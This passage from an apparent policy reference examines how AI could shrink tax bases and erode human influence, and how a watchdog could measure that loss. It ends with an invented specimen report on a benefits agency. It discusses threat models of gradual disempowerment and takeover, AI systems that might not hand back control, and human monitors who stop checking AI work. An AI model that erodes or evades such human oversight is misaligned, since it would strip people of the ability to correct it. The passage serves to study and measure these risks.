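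The Windfall Trust, a non-profit that studies the economic effects of AI, has modelled both this and the loss of profits to other countries. The OBR cites its paper *Mapping Tax Risks From Labour-Displacing AI* (2026). Ieong, Saputra and colleagues' summary of the research, *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, describes six scenarios for an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Over ten years, total tax revenue ranges from roughly unchanged to 15 per cent lower. Including the cost of supporting displaced workers, the worst case is a loss of 28 per cent.

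That is a larger and much faster loss than in Box 4.1, where revenue is about 10 per cent lower after 45 years. But large job losses need not bring large revenue losses. In the Windfall Trust's low-impact scenario, AI displaces 12 per cent of workers with almost no effect on revenue, according to the Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world*. Arun Advani, who directs a centre for tax research at Warwick University, told the newspaper that AI could improve the public finances if it made workers more productive instead of replacing them.

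### What could governments tax instead?

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider the extreme case in which machines can do virtually all paid work. They use a growth model like the OBR's, in which owners of capital receive a fraction α of output and workers receive the rest, 1 − α. Even at a rate of 100 per cent, a tax on labour income cannot raise more than the workers' share, and in practice it raises much less because people stop working. As α approaches 1, this maximum approaches zero. If wages were 20 per cent of GDP, for example, no tax on them could replace the 38 per cent of GDP that Britain now collects in all taxes.

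In this first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes such as VAT, which people pay when they spend money from any source, including wages, profits and inherited wealth. The government could return part of the revenue as an equal payment to everyone, which would help poorer people most. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid taxing the normal return on capital at this stage because that would discourage investment. They would tax unusually high profits from monopolies or scarce assets such as land, since companies would earn those profits even if they could not keep all of them.

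City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’* reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wants governments to rely less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on profits and capital gains. The company also suggests a tax on automated labour. Korinek and Lockwood, by contrast, think general taxes on robots or computing power would do more harm than good while people still consume most of what the economy produces.

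Korinek and Lockwood see a stronger case for taxing AI capital in a second stage, when autonomous AI systems produce and use most goods and services, for instance to build more computers. A tax on human consumption would then miss a growing part of the economy. They compare the problem to managing a fishery, where catching more fish today leaves fewer to breed. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 per cent.

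This theory is about which taxes to use and does not forecast revenue. It also assumes that people still control the government and can make autonomous AI systems pay, and the best tax rate is irrelevant if they cannot.

| Analysis | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OBR | British wages fall from 40 to 20 per cent of GDP by 2075-76, with GDP unchanged | Tax revenue 3.8 per cent of GDP lower |
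| Dynan and colleagues | Faster American growth for 30 years, with all gains going to capital | Federal debt 49 per cent of GDP lower, instead of 94 |
| Ieong and colleagues | AI displaces workers in an average OECD country over ten years | Revenue up to 15 per cent lower, or 28 per cent after support for workers |
| Korinek and Lockwood | AI can do virtually all paid work | Revenue from labour taxes approaches zero as a share of GDP |

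### Are the official assumptions out of date?

The OBR's central estimate, published in November 2025, is that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, which would make output per hour only about 2 per cent higher after ten years. AI has improved very quickly since then. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on the time the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year.

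More capable AI does not immediately raise productivity, because firms have to buy the systems, reorganise their work and find customers for the extra output. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. National statistics therefore do not yet show a break from the past. Even so, the speed of AI progress is a reason for the OBR to give more weight to the upper end of its own range.

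On 21 July 2026, at the Lords Economic Affairs Committee, Baroness Penn asked the OBR's David Miles what evidence would show which way AI was taking the economy. Miles said he would look for companies that expected strong demand but cut hiring because they were using AI in place of people. He was "not sure there are any obvious signs" of this yet.

Later figures weaken that remark for some jobs but do not overturn it for the whole economy. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. But the Philippine industry association says its members, who do much of this work for foreign companies, added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

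The American labour share has also fallen. The International Business Times reported in December that employee compensation (wages, salaries and benefits) was 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. It is unclear from this figure how much of the fall is due to AI, since profits can rise for many other reasons. The figure also does not cover Britain.

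Baroness Penn also warned that AI could change the economy so quickly that little time would pass between the first clear signs and a large effect. A watchdog that updates its long-term projections every two years could miss most of that period.

### Does a government listen to the people it taxes?

Kulveit and colleagues see a political danger in the same shift. A state funded by taxes on workers has a reason to listen to them, because it needs them to be healthy, educated and willing to work, and it loses revenue if they strike, emigrate or hide their income. If most of its revenue came from AI companies instead, it could ignore its citizens with less risk to its budget and would have more reason to avoid offending the companies.

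If this is right, the share of tax that comes from work is a measure of human influence as well as a fiscal statistic. On the figures in Box 4.1, taxes on wages fall from about 48 per cent of British tax revenue to 27 per cent. If the government then raised taxes on profits to recover all the lost revenue, the budget would look as healthy as in the baseline, but the share from wages would fall further, to 24 per cent. A fiscal watchdog could then report that the problem was solved, even though people's financial leverage over the state had halved.

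Consumption taxes would make the figure harder to interpret. Someone who lives on a government payment still pays VAT when they spend it, but the state is only getting some of its own money back. That person could not put pressure on the government by earning less.

British pensioners do not fit the theory well. They pay much less tax than workers, yet governments protected their income with the triple lock for more than a decade. Politicians listen to pensioners because so many of them vote. Paying tax is evidently only one source of influence, and voting can make up for paying less tax as long as elections still decide who governs.

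### Evidence from oil states

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer the closest test, because their governments can fund much of their spending without taxing workers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. Ross found evidence that low taxes and generous spending reduced people's demands for a say in government, and that oil money also paid for stronger security forces.

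Comparing countries can mislead, however. The Gulf monarchies were not democracies before they found oil, and a badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop anything else. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800. It found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals.

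In *The Big Oil Change*, Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined that evidence and argued that oil began to hinder moves to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept much more of the profit. Before then, a country could produce a lot of oil while its government received little of the money. This fits the tax argument well, since that argument is about how the state is funded, not how much the country produces. But the timing alone does not prove the argument, because many other things in world politics also changed after the 1970s.

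Experiments on taxation avoid some of these difficulties. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the government sent collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. The campaign made residents of those neighbourhoods about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government. The study does not show that the government then treated them better, and introducing a new tax in a very poor city is very different from the decline of an old one in Britain.

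Oil states sometimes respond to people they barely tax. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's rulers announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, jobs and benefits because they were afraid of unrest. The threat of unrest gives people influence even without taxes or free elections. That influence is weaker, because the government chose what to offer and could withdraw it once the danger had passed.

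Norway's experience suggests that a strong democracy can survive large oil revenues. Norway had been a strong democracy for decades before it found oil. It puts the state's oil income into a fund, and governments are meant to spend only the fund's expected return. But Norway also kept taxing its workers heavily, so its experience does not show what happens to a democracy that stops depending on those taxes.

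The comparison with oil states may also understate the risk from AI. An oil state still needs people to staff its ministries, army and police, and AI could eventually do much of that work. Governments were able to nationalise oil because it cannot leave the country, but an AI company may be able to move its profits and computers abroad. A government that depended on such companies could find it hard to act for its citizens even if it wanted to.

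## How loss of human influence could be measured

Institutions need more from people than taxes. Companies need staff and customers, armies need soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence keeps the economy, culture and the state roughly in line with what people want, often without anyone intending it. If AI makes people less necessary, a watchdog would want to measure how much influence they still have, which is harder than measuring money.

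### How people could lose influence

People have influence in the economy because they earn and spend. A company has to offer wages and conditions that workers will accept, and it makes what customers will pay for. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to competitors that don't. People as a group then earn a smaller share of national income, and companies have less reason to make what people want. In the extreme version of the argument, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

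Culture has depended on people because only they could create ideas, choose between them and pass them on. This limited how harmful an idea could become, since a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas themselves, and some people treat them as companions. Kulveit and colleagues expect that ideas could increasingly spread because they suit AI systems, whether or not the ideas are good for people.

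A government needs officials, soldiers and taxpayers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime and sided with the protesters, and Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day. An automated security force would do as its controllers wanted. Elections might continue, but a government that could run the country without its citizens would risk less by ignoring them.

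Losses in one area would spread to the others. Companies that profit from AI could use the money to lobby for weaker rules, which would let them replace more people. AI-written news could change what voters ask for. People can usually use one institution to correct another, for instance by voting for benefits when the economy fails them, but this works only if the institutions don't all fail together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly attributes humanity's past resilience to its having many separate parts that fail for different reasons.

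Kulveit and colleagues ask for measurements in each area.

| Area | What it has needed from people | Measurements that Kulveit and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | AI's share of GDP, major company decisions made mainly by AI, AI spending that nobody supervises |
| Culture | Creating and passing on ideas | Share of popular content made mainly by AI, number and depth of relationships between people and AI |
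| State | Taxes, administration and security | Complexity of laws, AI's role in courts, policymaking and security, how far democratic processes still affect outcomes |

One proposed measure is the complexity of laws, because people may become unable to understand legislation without AI's help. But long laws existed before AI did. Most of the other proposed measures track how much AI does, and the main dispute is whether AI doing more means that humans have less influence.

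### Objections and replies

AI could give people more influence if it works for them. A tenant could use it to understand a lease, and a small campaign group could analyse a bill as thoroughly as a large company does. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher who has modelled the loss of human agency, says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that his own agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations.

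Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that AI disobeys anyone, since competition could force every company to replace its staff even if each company's AI followed instructions perfectly. A loyal AI assistant can advise a person who has lost their job, but it can't restore the bargaining power they had because an employer needed them. So the objection is stronger when applied to what people can do by themselves than to what they can get from employers and governments.

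Another objection is that handing over a task does not mean losing control of it. People have long relied on doctors, pilots and civil servants. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude, gives the example of someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars. It does not count this as disempowerment, because the person can still see the world accurately and act on their values.

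Delegating a task to AI does not reduce people's influence as long as they can tell when the system is serving them badly and take the task back. Writing for RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons why they might not be able to take it back. AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be expensive and complicated. A measure of lost influence therefore needs to cover whether people can reverse the delegation as well as how much they delegate.

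A third objection is that the law still gives people all the formal power. Shareholders own companies, voters choose governments, and AI systems can do neither. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) replies that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. The British monarch, for example, still has the legal power to refuse assent to a bill, but no monarch has done so since 1708.

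Legal power is still worth more than that example suggests. A parliament that can pass a law requiring a human judge, and have it enforced, has real influence over AI. Shareholders' influence is also human influence, though the richest households own most shares. If a few hundred owners of AI companies could direct the economy, humans would technically still be in charge, but only a very small group of them.

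*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues unhindered, when in practice society shapes how a technology develops. Laws, strikes and public hostility could slow the replacement of people. This is a good reason to doubt any particular timetable, but individual companies still face pressure to automate. The criticism also strengthens the case for measurement, because nobody can work out from theory alone whether that pressure or society's resistance is stronger.

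### Who can decide

RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) is the most developed attempt to define a measure. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

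For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members are a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten ways to choose them. The table is this reference's own illustration of what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
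| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Giving AI two of five seats removes nine of the ten coalitions in which people can decide by themselves. The three remaining people can outvote the AI members only if they all agree. Most of the loss of influence comes with the first seat or two, but counting seats would show a steady decline.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose agency. Fewer people may take part in decisions, AI systems may join the group that decides, or AI may control the agenda by choosing which options people see. The last is hardest to detect. Suppose five people choose a new employee from three candidates after an AI system has rejected 197 others. All five seats still belong to people, so the first row of the table still applies, even though the system eliminated most of the candidates. Evaluators could measure its influence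 by returning a random sample of rejected candidates to the list and recording how often the committee picks one.

The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, so nobody outside it can decide anything without it. A watchdog could measure the distance from this state, much as a fiscal watchdog compares debt with a target. But that distance means little unless the watchdog also knows who is in the coalition, because the definition also fits a human dictator, and even a jury that must reach a unanimous verdict, where the only decisive coalition is the whole jury.

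Applying the model outside formal votes is even harder. A bank employee may have to approve every loan, yet in practice accept whatever the software recommends. RAND is working on "agency audits" that would assess how each new AI model affects human decision-making. Meanwhile, Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions a system handles.

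Override rates are easy to collect but ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how the company's own staff used Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software. Between August and December 2025, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because they had less to correct, but a falling override rate could equally mean that they had stopped checking.

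Tracking only how often users approve an AI's actions could wrongly suggest that human supervision is collapsing. New users of Claude Code let it work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for problems.

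A better test is to plant errors. The online essay *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending human supervisors examples that they should reject and counting how many they approve. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray pictures. The result would show whether people are still checking, which an override rate can't show. But a reader of the essay pointed out that a supervisor who spots an error may still fail to act, for instance because the organisation fears legal liability.

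### What people let AI decide for them

Sharma and colleagues have produced the largest direct measurement so far, analysing 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They define people as situationally disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the study mainly measured the potential for these harms.

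One AI model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical questions. A stronger model rated the rest on four levels, from none to severe. In a severe case, Claude might write every message someone sends to a romantic partner, or confirm someone's delusion about a government plot.

| Finding | Share of conversations, per cent |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076 |
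| Evidence that beliefs were actually distorted | 0.048 |
| Evidence that actions were actually distorted | 0.018 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8 |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1 |

A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. The evidence of actual harm includes people who sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

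Errors by the rating model could also make severe cases look more common than they are. Its rating was within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of cases, but a rating one level too high could count a moderate case as severe. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent.

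The study also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This weakens the idea that AI preserves people's influence simply by giving them what they want. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who gives feedback could explain the increase.

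The study has a more basic limitation as a measure of gradual disempowerment, which is that it covers individuals in single conversations with one company's product. A person could understand the world perfectly and act on their own values, yet have no influence over their employer or government. Sharma and colleagues say that the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe is more permanent and built into society's structure. They suggest that the two kinds of loss are linked, since teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

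### Who does the work

Companies and statisticians find it easier to count work. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on a six-level scale, from no AI to AI working alone.

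Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. AI did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of it. The speed of the rise depends partly on where the scale sets the threshold for AI "leading" a task. If many tasks are just below that threshold, a modest improvement can move them all above it within months.

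The index also covers Anthropic, which is likely to be far ahead of most other companies in using AI, and Anthropic's own model supplies the ratings. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures. For an outside assessment published two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information. However, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version to avoid helping its competitors.

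Above all, the 26 per cent figure does not show who decides what Anthropic does, since its managers may still choose which models to build and when to release them. The supervision figures in the same publication are more relevant to that question. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of AI activity each week, and IT之家 reports that about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. People therefore read roughly one flagged record in 2,000. That could be enough if the automated filters select the right records, but the filters now determine what the reviewers see, which is a form of agenda control.

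The labour share is the nearest equivalent for a whole economy. The American figure for pay and benefits, now 49.6 per cent, is official and goes back to 1929, so it is far better established than any of the AI indices.

Even so, the level of the labor share depends on how it is defined. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a measure that covers businesses and includes an estimate for the work of the self-employed. A Federal Reserve official said in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) that the share on this measure stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. It had therefore been falling for more than twenty years before AI could do much office work, so a watchdog would have to show that the fall had sped up before blaming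 AI.

A deeper problem with the labour share as a measure of human influence is that it can't show whether owners are still in control. In national accounts, income that doesn't go to workers goes to other people or to companies and governments that people own and run. People would therefore still legally receive all income if the labour share fell to zero. A falling labour share may indicate only that power is moving from workers to owners.

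### Four things to measure

These measures capture four different things, which matter in different ways for human influence.

| What is measured | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done by people | Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development | People may still set the goals |
| Share of decisions made by people | People make most planning decisions in coding sessions | Human approval may be a formality |
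| Ability to reverse a decision | Only 0.8 per cent of AI agents' actions appear irreversible | Many reversible steps can add up to an irreversible change |
| Ability to do without the system | Doctors found fewer growths without AI after they had become used to it | Tests are costly and can be risky |

The amount of work people do is the easiest thing to measure because work leaves records. Companies know how many hours they pay for and which lines of code a model wrote. But a person can do very little of the work and keep all the influence, as the owner of a house does when builders put it up. People can also do all the work with little influence, as warehouse workers may when software tells them what to lift. The amount of work matters mainly when it gives people bargaining power, such as the ability to strike or withhold taxes.

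The same organisation can score very differently on the first two measures. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. This evidence suggests that people still directed much of the work after handing over most of the writing.

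Counting decisions requires someone to judge which ones matter. If a manager makes nine minor choices and lets an AI system decide whether to close a factory, the manager has made 90 per cent of the decisions but not the most important one. People also tend to be less closely involved in harder tasks. In its February study of AI agents, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones.

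Whether people can reverse a decision is more informative, but it should not be judged one action at a time. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by AI agents and found that 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Suppose a benefits office replaces one caseworker a month with AI. It could reverse any one of those steps by hiring someone, but after ten years it may have nobody left who knows how to assess a claim or train a recruit. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, including whether they have kept the necessary expertise.

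Researchers can directly measure how well people work without AI by taking it away. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to look for growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign AI at random, so changes in workload or in the patients could explain part of the fall. Still, the result measures dependence on AI, which usage figures would not.

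Dependence may also have a threshold. In a model from MIT, people put less effort into learning when AI gives them good answers. Because their learning also adds to what everyone knows, the common stock of knowledge shrinks. Moderately accurate AI can still make people better off on balance, but very accurate AI can push that stock below a level from which it does not recover. If this is right, a good AI system may be more dangerous to human skills than a mediocre one, and a watchdog would need to test those skills before they fell too far. The model does not show where the threshold lies in practice.

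### One index or several measures

None of these four things has a measure equivalent to debt as a share of GDP. A government can add what it owes a pension fund to what it owes a foreign bank, but nobody can add a court ruling, a hiring decision and a popular song to get a total amount of influence. Debt also follows an equation, in which this year's deficit adds a known amount to what the government owes. No similar equation shows how much influence a ministry gives up when AI drafts its regulations, or how much it would regain by taking back half of the drafting.

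A government is also a single debtor, whereas humanity has no central authority and no stated goals, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out. Without agreed goals, it is hard to tell whether an outcome reflects what people wanted. For example, a factory's shareholders may vote for a closure that its workers feared.

Researchers have nevertheless proposed single scores. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores human influence from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong human influence). It treats the score as conceptual shorthand and acknowledges that it does not show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a composite measure of several kinds of power held by groups involved in AI. This could help show whether a few companies are gaining power over everyone else, but because it compares groups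 of people and organisations, it would not directly show whether AI systems were replacing human judgement.

Any composite score has the problem that someone must choose the weights. The table compares two imaginary futures, scoring each measure from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean more human influence.

| Measure | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done by people | 20 | 80 |
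| Share of decisions made by people | 70 | 70 |
| Ability to reverse decisions | 90 | 30 |
| Ability to do without AI | 60 | 60 |
| **Simple average** | **60** | **60** |
| **Average with 40 per cent weight on reversal, 10 per cent on work and 25 per cent on each of the others** | **70.5** | **52.5** |

With equal weights, the two futures get the same score. In Future A, people have handed over most of the work but could take it back, while in Future B they still do most of the work but can undo little of what AI decides. Anyone who accepts the argument about reversibility would prefer Future A. Someone who thinks bargaining power comes mainly from work could choose weights that favour Future B, and no statistical technique can settle the disagreement.

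An index has the advantage that newspapers can easily report one number and ministers can't ignore the bad parts of it. With separate measures, a government can point to whichever one looks best, as Douglas Elmendorf warned about fiscal rules. A long list makes this easier. The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to follow indicators across the economy, culture and social systems, and in such a wide range some will nearly always be improving.

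For now, a small set of separate measures is better than a single index, provided that the watchdog fixes the measures in advance and gives most prominence to whether people can reverse decisions and do without AI. A newspaper can print four or five figures together. Each can also keep its own unit, so readers can see that a doctor's detection rate has fallen by six percentage points instead of learning that an index has dropped from 61 to 59. An index would lose little information if the measures rose and fell together for many years. In Future B they do not, and a simple average would hide the loss of reversibility.

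## Writing a regular report on human influence

Nobody yet collects the data needed to report on human influence across a whole country, but a watchdog could write a report on a single public service. Benefit decisions are a good place to start because they matter a lot to claimants and leave detailed records. The example report below covers an imaginary agency that decides disability benefit claims, and all its figures and dates are invented.

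### A specimen report on benefit decisions

The agency receives 20,000 claims a week. For most of them, an AI system reads the medical evidence and drafts a decision, which a caseworker approves or changes. Without AI, a trained caseworker can decide 20 claims a week, so the agency, which has 700 caseworkers, would need 1,000 to handle every claim.

The headline measure is unaided capacity, the share of a normal week's claims that staff could decide properly without AI:

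unaided capacity = qualified caseworkers × claims each can decide in a week ÷ claims received in a week

For this agency it is 700 × 20 ÷ 20,000, or 70 per cent. Caseworkers count as qualified only if, in the past year, they have passed a test that requires them to decide old claims without AI. Otherwise the agency could count people who have forgotten the rules after years of approving drafts.

| Per cent | March 2026 | March 2027 |
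|---|---|---|
| Unaided capacity | 88 | 70 |
| Planted errors that caseworkers catch | 81 | 64 |
| Wrong refusals that a person corrects within a month of a complaint | 72 | 58 |
| Claims for which AI drafts the decision | 55 | 85 |
| Final decisions that auditors judge wrong | 9 | 6 |

The last row belongs in the report even though it measures accuracy, not influence. In this example, the agency is making fewer mistakes with AI, but its staff are getting worse at noticing the ones that remain. A report that left out the gain in accuracy would make a useful system look only harmful.

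The baseline assumes unchanged policy, so the report's writers must decide what counts as current policy. In the specimen, the agency has a plan to recruit caseworkers but has hired none for two years. The specimen's baseline therefore assumes that a fifth of caseworkers leave each year and that the agency does not replace them. It uses the agency's actual practice because the OBR's baseline has repeatedly looked too optimistic when governments failed to carry out planned tightening.

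The two alternative scenarios keep the same policy but change the circumstances. In one, 40 per cent of caseworkers leave each year because they expect AI to take their jobs. In the other, claimants use AI to fill in the forms, and claims grow by 10 per cent a year. Varying claims as well as departures avoids repeating the OBR's mistake with inflation in its pandemic scenarios.

| Unaided capacity, per cent | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
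|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 56 | 45 | 36 |
| Faster departures | 70 | 42 | 25 | 15 |
| More claims | 70 | 51 | 37 | 27 |

### What it costs to restore capacity

The counterpart to the fiscal gap is the cost of bringing unaided capacity to a chosen level by a chosen date. The specimen sets a target of 60 per cent by March 2032 because 60 per cent of claims come from people with no other income, and the agency would most need to decide those claims if the AI system failed.

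Training a recruit costs £50,000 a year, including wages. Recruits qualify in one year while the agency still has plenty of experienced staff to teach them. Three years later, the agency has only about half as many experienced caseworkers, training takes two years, and a third of recruits fail.

| | Start in March 2027 | Start in March 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits needed by March 2032 | 540 | 560 |
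| Training cost | £27 million | £56 million |
| Wages of extra caseworkers in the meantime | £33 million | – |
| **Total** | **£60 million** | **£56 million** |

Waiting doubles the cost of training but is slightly cheaper overall because the agency saves three years of wages. A finance ministry would notice this, so the report should include both costs. The case for starting now depends on what the extra caseworkers do in the meantime, such as checking drafts more carefully, and on the risk of leaving the agency short of people. Unaided capacity stays below the 60 per cent target from late 2027 until 2032 if the agency waits, but only for a few months, before the first recruits qualify, if it starts now.

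### A week without the AI system

The stress test assumes that the agency loses its AI system for a week. In March 2027 its staff could decide 14,000 of the 20,000 claims, including all 12,000 from people with no other income. By 2030 they could decide only about 7,200 in the baseline, so 4,800 people with no other income would have to wait. If staff left faster than in the baseline, about 9,000 of these people would have to wait.

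This could result from a government order as well as a technical failure. New Zealand's *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* lets the Public Service Commissioner order government agencies to stop using a particular supplier or product if it threatens national security, and agencies must comply. Such an order against an AI supplier could last much longer than a week.

The same law requires each agency to have arrangements for delivering its critical services during any disruption, and to show the Commissioner its plan on request. This is a useful starting point for a stress test, but an agency could meet such a requirement by contracting with a second AI supplier, whose system might fail for the same reason or fall under the same order. The specimen therefore assumes that no other AI is available.

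Caseworkers who can decide 20 claims in a normal week may manage fewer in an emergency, so one office should test the calculation by working without AI for a day every quarter. If its staff decide only three-quarters of the expected number, the watchdog can lower its estimate of unaided capacity from 70 per cent to about 53.

### Three risks and a date for the reply

Each entry in the specimen's risk register has a trigger and an action that follows from it. The OBR's register has neither.

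| Risk | Likelihood by 2030 | Size | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers leave and nobody replaces them | Already happening | High | Unaided capacity below 82 per cent | Train 100 recruits a year |
| Human approval becomes a formality | Already happening | Medium | Staff catch fewer than 70 per cent of planted errors for two months in a row | Give each caseworker fewer drafts to check |
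| The supplier changes the system in ways the agency does not understand | Medium | High | An update arrives without test results | Return to the previous version |

A more capable model could worsen all three risks in the same month. Its drafts would be more convincing, managers would see less need for staff, and its inner workings might be harder to test. The register should mention this shared cause so that readers do not treat the risks as independent.

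The trigger is 82 per cent, well above the target of 60, because the agency needs time to react. If the minister takes six weeks to reply, recruitment takes three months and training takes a year, nearly 17 months pass before the first recruits qualify. At the baseline rate of departures, capacity falls by 27 per cent in that time, so the agency has to act when capacity reaches 60 ÷ 0.73, or 82 per cent. Capacity fell below that level in the summer of 2026.

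A slower reply requires an earlier trigger. If the minister took nine months to reply, as the Treasury did with the OBR's 2024 report, the trigger would have to be 94 per cent. If 40 per cent of caseworkers left each year, the trigger would have to be above 100 per cent even if the minister replied in six weeks. No warning would then come early enough, and the agency would have to keep people in training all the time.

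The timetable for a reply would be as follows:

- **1 March 2027:** the watchdog publishes the report.
- **12 April 2027:** the minister states whether the government accepts the baseline, and what it will do about each trigger the agency has crossed.
- **31 May 2027:** the national audit office publishes its assessment of the reply.

If the minister misses the April deadline, the actions in the register begin automatically and only a vote in parliament can stop them. Parliament might well vote to stop them, as the US House of Representatives suspended its procedure for Medicare warnings. But members of parliament would then have to defend a public decision to let the agency lose its staff.

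### How far ahead and how often?

The report's horizon and frequency should depend on different things. The horizon has to be long enough for people to act on a warning. In the specimen, replying, recruiting and training take nearly 17 months now, and well over two years once most of the experienced staff have gone. A three-year projection covers both cases with some time to spare. Fifty-year projections are useful for public debt because of population ageing, which is far more predictable than anything about the future of a benefits office.

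How often the report is published should depend on how quickly the cause of the problem changes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues for METR, 2026) found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The table applies that rate to different reporting intervals.

| Interval | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
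| Six weeks, the specimen's deadline for a reply | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| Three months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
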